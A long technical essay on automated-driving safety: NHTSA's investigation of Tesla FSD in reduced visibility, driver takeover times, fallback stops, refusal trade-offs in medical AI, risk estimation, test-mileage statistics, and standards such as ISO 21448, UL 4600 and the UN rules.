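Some limits of an operational design domain are easy to check. The car can measure its speed and look up the type of road on a map. Weather limits are harder, because somebody has to turn them into numbers. According to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, which relays a report by Electrek, Tesla's guide for emergency services describes the Cybercab as operating in moderate rain, fog or snow. The car has no driver to judge whether fog is still moderate, so it needs a threshold, such as a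 visibility of 200 m, and a way to measure visibility.

A car that knows how far ahead it can detect an obstacle does not need a verdict on the weather. It can solve the stopping-distance formula for speed. With detection distance D, delay t and deceleration a, the highest speed from which it can still stop is

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

With the usual half-second delay, this gives:

| Detection distance | Dry road (6 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) |
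|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 30.0 m/s | 24.9 m/s |
| 75 m | 27.1 m/s | 22.6 m/s |
| 50 m | 21.7 m/s | 18.1 m/s |
| 30 m | 16.2 m/s | 13.6 m/s |

This suits fog that thickens gradually, but it works less well when a car leaves a tunnel and faces the sun. If the detection distance suddenly drops from 90 m to 50 m, the car should be travelling at 21.7 m/s. Slowing to that speed at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 107 m, more than twice the new detection distance. The car would have to brake more sharply, which is difficult to justify when the alert may well be false, or use the map and the time of day to predict glare and slow down before the tunnel ends.

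### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The best-documented case of a suspected failure to detect degraded performance is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after cars with FSD engaged entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian, and another led to a reported injury.

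The agency first described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 it had narrowed this to the degradation detection system failing to detect degraded performance and warn the driver. The narrower complaint is easier to judge because it is reasonable to expect a car to detect a dust cloud, even if its camera cannot see through it.

Tesla has had such a detection system since mid-2021, when it began to drop radar. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026. The crash, or the duty to report it, therefore probably prompted the update.

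By then the agency had counted nine crashes, still with one death. In those it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there may be others.

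Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Even if it had prevented all three, Tesla's analysis implies that the other six would still have happened. Nine crashes are also too few for a reliable percentage. If they were a random sample, the true share of crashes that the update might have affected could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 70%.

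The agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the same day. The opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents for study. It raises concerns about both the detection system Tesla first deployed and the updated version. At that point the agency did not know when the update had been released or which cars had it.

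On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 numbered requests. It excludes conditions the car can clear itself, for instance with wipers or headlights. For other conditions, it asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, to decide whether to stay engaged, and to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. These intervals matter more than whether an alert appeared. If the system takes one second to recognise the problem and another half second to alert the driver, who then takes three seconds to respond, a car at 30 m/s travels 135 m before anyone acts.

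The letter also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real cases. It requests the same counts of correct and incorrect results, and the size of the training data, for two versions of the detection software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. Both therefore appear to be trained models, which would need enough examples of fog, glare and dust, as the driving model does.

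Another request concerns the "FSD Degraded" alert, which Tesla changed from red to yellow in 2024, when it also removed the chime. Tesla's reasons are not public. If most of the alerts were false, a less intrusive one would annoy drivers less, but drivers can notice a silent yellow message only if they look at the screen. The letter also asks whether each of 15 public statements, including Tesla's post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", implies more capability than the system has. Drivers who believed that post would have little reason to take over in fog.

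One request names an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss. This would fit the general case for adding radar, but the title alone is weak evidence, and the document remains confidential.

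Most of Tesla's side of the case is not public. NHTSA sent Tesla its first questions on 5 November 2024 in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its answer secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. A later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

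Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, Newsday reported in covering a separate investigation of traffic violations. Tesla does give these instructions, and they put the legal duty on the driver. But the argument is a weaker answer to this complaint, because a driver who sees fog still can't tell what the camera is missing.

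On an earnings call in April 2025, the company also described a technical solution, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation from glare. If the software works from the sensor's raw counts, it could recover faint differences that ordinary image processing discards, but nothing from pixels that are already full. The July letter asks which cars have the feature and how it performs.

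Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply, with possible penalties of up to $27,874 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and the reduction of false alarms. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which runs to October 2026, shows neither outcome for this investigation.

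### How long drivers take

In the running example, the car detects the stopped vehicle from 90 m away and travels that entire distance during a 3-second takeover. The driver would start braking at the moment of impact. To stop in time, the car would have to request the takeover 165 m from the vehicle, long before detecting it. A handover can therefore work only if the glare itself triggers it, before the car detects an obstacle.

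In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. The average was 2.7 seconds, although the averages from individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or other device, and less time when the situation was urgent.

Without urgency, people take much more time. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to resume control when they were ready:

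| Takeover | Time | Distance at 30 m/s | Distance including braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 129 studies | 2.7 s | 82 m | 157 m |
| Simulator, median, watching the road | 4.6 s | 137 m | 212 m |
| Simulator, median, reading | 6.1 s | 182 m | 257 m |
| Simulator, slowest driver | 25.7 s | 771 m | 846 m |

These times end when the driver takes control, but drivers need longer to regain good control. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Christian Gold and colleagues found that drivers with 5 seconds' warning acted sooner than those with 7 seconds, but made worse decisions and checked their mirrors less.

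These figures may overstate the delay for a driver who is already watching the road, as someone supervising FSD should be, but they understate it for an inattentive driver. After a Tesla hit a parked police car in California on 13 October 2026, its driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, according to Digital Trends, though investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

Tesla uses a cabin camera to check whether drivers are watching the road. According to the owner's manual, Digital Trends reports, this monitoring does not work when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers are most likely to wear sunglasses when the sun is low. Low sun can therefore disable the monitoring while also blinding the front camera and dazzling the driver, so the system and its backup can fail from the same cause.

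### Stopping without a driver

If nobody takes over, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable and usually stopped state. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to take over before the car starts to stop by itself. The car then brakes at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on. From 30 m/s, it covers at least 300 m while it waits for the driver and at least another 112 m while it brakes.

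The vehicle still has to steer and avoid obstacles over those 412 m, using sensing it has just found to be inadequate. The rule allows an immediate stop after a severe failure, but even that takes 112 m at that deceleration. This is a practical reason to add backup sensors that the glare does not affect, since they only have to be good enough to get the vehicle to the hard shoulder.

Stopping also creates a hazard for others. If a car stops in its lane because of low sun, the next car approaches it in the same glare and, if it has the same camera, may not detect it. Where there is a hard shoulder or lay-by, driving further at low speed to reach it is better than stopping in the lane.

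The problem grows when many vehicles stop for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions, some for long periods, and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said in a blog post three days later that its cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm what it plans to do. The power cut produced so many requests at once that they backed up, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

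Delays can build up abruptly once requests exceed what the staff can answer. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and usually receive 20, so no car waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After half an hour, 1,500 cars are waiting, the last of them for 15 minutes. (These numbers are invented, as Waymo did not publish its own.) The fallback works when cars need help one at a time, but it had not been sized for an event that affects many cars at once.

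Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It planned to send cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This seems sensible for dark traffic lights, which the cars had mostly handled well, but it also means accepting a somewhat higher risk at each junction in return for fewer blocked streets. Waymo's account includes no figures for that trade-off. That evening, the company also told its cars to pull over and park, which would have been a better first response than waiting in the junction, and then brought them back to their depots in groups.

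### The price of a refusal

The retinal screening system that Google tested in Thailand rejected photographs that were too poor to grade reliably. NHTSA suspects that FSD lacks this ability to recognize inadequate input. Emma Beede and colleagues, most of them at Google, observed the screening system's use in 11 clinics between November 2018 and August 2019 and published their findings in 2020.

Nurses had previously sent photographs to specialists and waited weeks for the results. The new system could answer within minutes, and in earlier tests it had been about as accurate as specialists. But it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months. Many clinics had no room they could darken, which made the photographs too dark. Some nurses were frustrated because they believed they could read the rejected images themselves.

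Under the study's original rules, a rejection meant the patient was referred to an eye specialist at another hospital, so someone with healthy eyes could miss a day's work and have to make a long journey. Nurses also spent time retaking photographs, and slow internet connections held up the queue.

The rejections may still have been right, since a confident wrong answer could have cost someone their sight. A system should refuse to answer when

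(chance of an error) × (harm of an error) > harm of a refusal

If a missed case is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary journey, the system should refuse whenever the chance of missing a case exceeds 2%. That chance may have been above 2% for some of the rejected images that nurses found readable and below it for others. Beede and colleagues did not measure how accurate the system would have been on those images.

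Reducing the burden of each refusal is often easier than reducing the number of refusals. The team changed the rules so that a specialist first reviewed a rejected photograph and the patient's records, and called the patient in only if necessary. If this review is a tenth as burdensome as the journey, and few patients then need to travel, the system can refuse a photograph when its chance of error is about 0.2% and still do more good than harm. Darkening the room helps in a different way, by producing photographs the system can grade.

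## Estimating the risk and arguing that it is acceptable

No combination of sensors, models and fallbacks can eliminate the risk of hitting a stopped vehicle in low sun. A car's maker therefore has to estimate the remaining risk and convince itself, and often a regulator, that it is low enough. This takes some arithmetic and much argument about whether the numbers used are reliable.

### The ISO 21448 process

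In ISO 21448, its standard on performance insufficiencies in vehicles, ISO sorts situations by whether the maker knows about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low sun behind a stopped vehicle | The same vehicle under an overcast sky |
| Unknown | A flooded road that nobody considered | An oddly painted lorry that nobody considered, which the car handles well |

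A maker can fill in the bottom row only in hindsight. *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing and simulation, describes the goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones.

The maker first specifies what the function should do, where, and with which sensors. It then lists the hazards, such as failing to brake for a stopped vehicle, judges how severe and how controllable each one is, and sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. Next, it looks for the performance insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could lead to each hazard, and assesses whether the car's response to them is acceptable.

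If the response to low sun is unacceptable, the maker can fit a better camera, restrict the function to lower speeds in such light, or hand control to the driver. The maker also has to address foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. Each change alters the specification, so the maker has to repeat the analysis.

Testing of the known scenarios covers sensing, planning and braking separately, and then the whole car. For the unknown ones, the maker needs a method that does not depend on its own list, such as long drives in ordinary traffic. Counting the conditions that appear only once helps to judge the result. If 100,000 hours of driving revealed 12 triggering conditions exactly once each, new ones are probably still turning up at a rate of about 12 per 100,000 hours. (With a heavy tail of rare hazards, that rate falls very slowly.)

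Someone then weighs all the results and recommends for or against release. The 2022 edition added a step in which the maker watches for new problems after the sale. This step depends on good records, and Tesla's were incomplete for crashes in poor visibility.

In its comments on a draft, ASAM noted that the standard did not explain how to combine simulation with track tests and real driving, a combination it considered crucial.

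### How much risk is acceptable

ISO 21448 leaves the acceptance criteria to the maker. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that makers use to justify them:

| Principle | The new system should |
|---|---|
| GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good") | be at least as safe overall as what it replaces |
| Positive risk balance | prevent more harm than it adds |
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | carry no risk that the maker could reduce at reasonable cost |
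| Minimal endogenous mortality | add very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group |

These principles can lead to very different limits. Engineers often translate the last one into a limit of one death per 100,000 people per year from any one technology. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths on US roads in 2025, or about 11 per 100,000 people. If every car in the country drove itself as safely as people drive now, the technology would satisfy the first principle but exceed the last one's limit by a factor of about eleven.

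A system can have a positive risk balance and still shift harm from one group to another. An automated car that avoids drunk-driving crashes but sometimes misses pedestrians at dusk may save lives overall while endangering people who walk home from work in winter. To avoid this, the manufacturer has to set a risk limit for each kind of situation as well as for the total.

The chosen criterion then becomes a validation target to test against. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of one undesired event per million kilometres. US roads had about one death per 146 million km in 2025, so a system that just met this target would match the death rate of human driving only if about one in 146 of these events were fatal.

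### Adding up the rate of harm

To estimate the total, engineers add up the contributions of all the conditions they know about:

R = Σ λ_i · p_i · q_i · h_i

Here R is the rate of harm per hour and λ_i is how often the car meets condition i. p_i is the probability that performance is insufficient in that condition, q_i the probability that nothing catches the error, and h_i the probability that harm follows.

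Suppose the car comes up behind a stopped vehicle in low sun once in 100 hours. The system misses the vehicle in one case out of 100, the driver or a second sensor fails to catch the miss in one out of 10, and one out of 10 uncaught misses injures someone. This condition then contributes

10⁻² per hour × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

or one injury in a million hours. In a fleet of 3 million cars driven 400 hours a year each, that is 1,200 injuries a year from a single condition.

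The multiplication is correct only if each chance applies to cases in which the previous steps have already gone wrong. A driver who catches nine misses out of ten in ordinary light will catch fewer when the sun that blinded the camera is also in the driver's eyes. If the driver misses 80% of these cases and, because nobody brakes, 30% of them cause an injury, the result is

10⁻² per hour × 10⁻² × 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

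which is 24 times higher. The fleet now has 28,800 injuries a year. Each of the original figures could have come from a careful test, so long as somebody tested the driver on cloudy days.

Unknown conditions are a worse problem because the sum omits them. Fifty known conditions that each contribute 10⁻⁸ per hour add up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. One overlooked condition that contributes 10⁻⁶ per hour would triple the total, and estimating the other fifty more precisely would not reveal it.

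Test driving can put a limit on what the list has missed. Dangerous actions are far more common than injuries, so estimating their rate takes much less driving. If only one dangerous action in 100 would injure someone, a limit of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour allows 10⁻⁵ dangerous actions per hour. By the rule derived below, 300,000 hours without a dangerous action would then support the injury limit, instead of 30 million hours without an injury. But the factor of 100 comes from the product of q and h, so this reduction in driving depends on the same assumption that failed in low sun.

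### How far a test fleet has to drive

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to demonstrate their safety by driving alone. If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving D miles without one is

e^(−rD)

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the fleet has to drive so far that a car with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of causing no deaths. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives

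D = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3/r

Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes the report's main example. At the US rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years.

The latest full-year rate, for 2025, is 1.10. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, released on 10 November 2026, estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The first half of 2025 had also been lower than the year as a whole, at 1.05, so the full-year figure is probably the fairer comparison. If deaths occur during the test, the distance grows:

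| Deaths during the test | Miles needed at 1.10 | Miles needed at 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 294 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 465 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 617 million |
| 5 | 956 million | 1.03 billion |

A safe car can easily fail the test in the first row. One that causes half as many deaths as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 272 million miles without a death. Small improvements take far longer to demonstrate. If a car causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, its fleet would need to drive about 13 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it is better at all.

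Driverless Future, a site about self-driving cars, calls these conclusions untenable in their usual form because of "major oversights and mistakes" in the statistics. One fair objection is that the calculation ignores everything a maker knows before the first test drive. Suppose that, after simulations and track tests, an engineer is 90% sure that a car causes deaths at a tenth of the human rate, and sees a 10% chance that it causes them at three times the human rate. After only 23 million miles without a death, the engineer should be 95% sure of the lower rate. But this result depends on the original 90%, which a sceptic may not accept.

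Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, so their result is better read as a case for combining test driving with other methods than as proof that safety can never be established.

Their calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the car stays the same, whereas makers keep changing the software. The Waymo release that made cars drive past stopped school buses came after tens of millions of driverless miles. A company that restarted its count of miles after every update would never finish, but if it never restarted the count, years of good results from older versions could obscure a dangerous update.

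### What company mileage can support

Waymo had driven more than 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row of the table. That row applies only if nobody has died in a crash involving one of its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, killing a person in another vehicle. Counting that death raises the distance to 431 million miles, even though the Waymo was standing still. Leaving it out unfairly favors Waymo, because the national rate includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers did nothing wrong.

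Testing the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes takes much less driving, because these crashes are more frequent. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had two, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99%. That result would leave little doubt that the cars' serious crash rate was below the human benchmark, provided the benchmark covers the same streets at the same times of day.

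Tesla counted no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles, whereas it expected human drivers to have 9.1 injury collisions over that distance. This would also be hard to explain by luck, because a system as dangerous as those drivers would have about one chance in 9,000 of such a record. The result depends heavily on Tesla's narrow way of counting injuries. The distance is also too short for a useful estimate of the risk of death, because human drivers would have caused only about 0.03 deaths over it.

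Supervised Full Self-Driving has covered 16.7 billion miles, so sample size is no longer the problem. At the 2025 rate, average US driving would have caused about 184 deaths over that distance. But the data from these miles reflect the combined performance of the system and an attentive driver, in newer cars than average and on roads where people chose to switch it on. More miles of the same kind would make the result more precise, but would not show how the system would perform alone.

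Reuters reported in October 2026 that Tesla's European sample was too small to compare crash rates. The 3/r rule gives the distance needed for such a comparison. If human drivers on similar roads have one injury crash per 2 million km, a fleet needs to drive 6 million km without one to show that its rate is no higher. A system three times as dangerous as those drivers would still have a 41% chance of driving 600,000 km without an injury crash.

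### Injecting sensor insufficiencies

Road tests rarely produce dangerous moments, so developers also create them on purpose. ISO's test methods include injecting potential triggering conditions. In a simulator, a developer can insert a model of a sensor's weakness between the simulated sensor and the driving software, such as one that removes lidar points beyond a certain distance. The developer repeats the same scenario, making the weakness more severe each time, until the car behaves dangerously, and then estimates how often real sensors reach that severity. The lidar tests described earlier, which shortened the range or added noise, used this method.

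The developer has to choose where to insert the error. Deleting a vehicle from the list of detected objects takes one line of code and tests the planner but bypasses the detector. Adding glare to the raw image tests the whole chain, but it requires much more computing and a realistic model of the lens.

The injected errors also have to last as long as real ones, since independent random misses would make the car look much safer than it is.

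Engineers can check whether an injected error is realistic by making three comparisons. First, they record a target in real fog or glare, reproduce the scene in the simulator, and compare the number, position and strength of the lidar points or the brightness of the pixels. Second, they compare how the real and simulated data affect the detector, because a simulated image can look right to a person and still affect a model differently from a real one. Third, they check on a test track whether the real car brakes where the simulated one did.

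Small differences between simulated and real detection distances can determine whether a car stops in time. Suppose the simulated car detects a target in fog at 60 m, while the real one detects it at 52 m. At 23 m/s, with the usual half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 56 m to stop. It stops 4 m short of the target in simulation, but on the road it hits the target at 6.6 m/s (24 km/h). Engineers also need to run these checks on weather and targets they did not use to tune the model, since a simulator can match one fog chamber very closely and still be inaccurate in other fog.

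A proposed amendment to the UN rules on automated driving, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (June 2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

### What the standards and laws ask for

The UN rules are the newest of the documents on these risks. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a corresponding UN Regulation, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the UN Regulation as No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Adoption in Geneva does not by itself change the law everywhere. Bennett Jones, a Canadian law firm, expects Canada to update its own standards in the coming years.

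Both texts rely on a safety case and do not set a single performance figure. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* reports that the draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the final framework also requires a safety management system, meaning that the company must have procedures for finding and correcting hazards.

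For low sun, a safety case might claim that the car never drives too fast to stop within its current detection distance. The maker would support this with glare tests of the camera, measurements of the slowest computing runs, and evidence that the car detects when glare has shortened its view. Omissions are the main weakness of a safety case, as they are of the sum of risks. An assessor can challenge any of the evidence presented, but may not notice that nobody made a claim about the wet road.

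The rules do not cover assisted driving, CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports. That excludes supervised Full Self-Driving.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address, including sensor degradation, hardware faults and departure from the operational design domain, and it calls for independent assessment. Koopman, its principal author, chose these lists to keep developers from forgetting relevant topics, an approach the UN rules use less. The lists help with conditions that somebody has thought of before, but not with new ones.

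ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to define the inputs the AI must handle, derive safety requirements from those inputs and link each requirement to the training data. They must also monitor the system in use and approve it again after every modification. The standard extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but does not replace them.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how hard it is to write such requirements well. Their example module, which checks whether a car is inside its operational design domain, must classify at least 99% of cases correctly, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and produce a confidence score at least five times per second. If each score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy permits 180 errors an hour at the minimum scoring rate, 1,800 times as many as the ten-hour limit permits. The researchers present the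 list as a proof of concept, but a supplier and a carmaker could easily sign a contract with the same ambiguity.

For AI outside vehicles, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes AI used inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has the same title and is meant to add requirements in Part 1, which became a project in May 2024. Part 3, a collection of examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

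Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these texts that is general law. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Makers may use backups to achieve this, and they must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. The article does not apply directly to cars, but the EU must take it into account when it writes vehicle rules.

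| Document | Environment | Sensors | Hardware | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Define the inputs the AI must handle | Cover their limits in requirements and data | Mostly left to ISO 26262 | Published, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Describes drift | Describes drift and faults | Describes faults | Published, no requirements; successor in development |
| UL 4600 | Argue safety inside the domain and on leaving it | Argue about limits and degradation | Argue about faults | Published, voluntary |
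| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Resist errors from the environment | Not named | Resist faults, for example with backups | Adopted, but duties for high-risk systems not yet in application |
| UN rules | Argue that no unreasonable risk remains | Part of the safety case | Part of the safety case | Adopted in June 2026 |

None of the five documents gives a detection distance in glare, a miss rate or a limit on silent data corruption. This is sensible because they cover many kinds of machine, and the right detection distance depends on speed and brakes. But two companies can then comply with the same text and accept very different risks. The UN drafts rely on the safety case and on monitoring and reporting in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so regulators may discover the difference only after the cars are on the road.

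### Components classed as not safety-relevant

A hazard can also escape analysis because analysts judged the component harmless at an earlier step. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, the driver's ability to control it, and exposure, or how often the relevant situation occurs. The ratings determine a class from D, the strictest, down to A. Hazards below A are classed as QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality control is enough. Half of the 36 possible combinations of ratings fall into QM, including some with life-threatening injuries, if the situation is rare enough and drivers can usually control the hazard.

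Abbaspour and colleagues argue that this leads engineers to overlook dangerous AI components. In their example, described earlier, a car wrongly offers hands-off driving because it mistakes its road for a nearby motorway. In their fault analysis, they rate the hazard QM because the situation is rare and the driver is responsible for the car.

Discounting risk by the exposure rating is reasonable for random faults but works poorly for performance insufficiencies. Suppose a situation occurs once in 100 hours and takes up 1% of driving time. A momentary fault that appears once in 100,000 hours coincides with it once in 10 million hours. If the situation itself causes an AI component to fail one time in ten, that failure happens once in 1,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often, although the situation is equally rare in both cases.

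The existing standards already deal with this if engineers apply them together. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires a closer look at any hazard that could injure someone and that drivers cannot always control, whatever its class under ISO 26262. They found the hazard in their example by applying ISO 21448 as written. This suggests that engineers are at fault when they treat a QM rating as permission to skip the ISO 21448 analysis, and that clearer instructions would help more than another standard.

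It is not clear how many engineers do so. The paper attributes the mistake to "some individuals" without survey or crash data, and it assumes, without measuring, that the risk in its example is too high. All four authors work for Qualcomm, which sells chips and software for driving systems. An auditor could test the criticism fairly easily by counting how many of the QM-rated AI components in a few production cars ever went through an ISO 21448 analysis.
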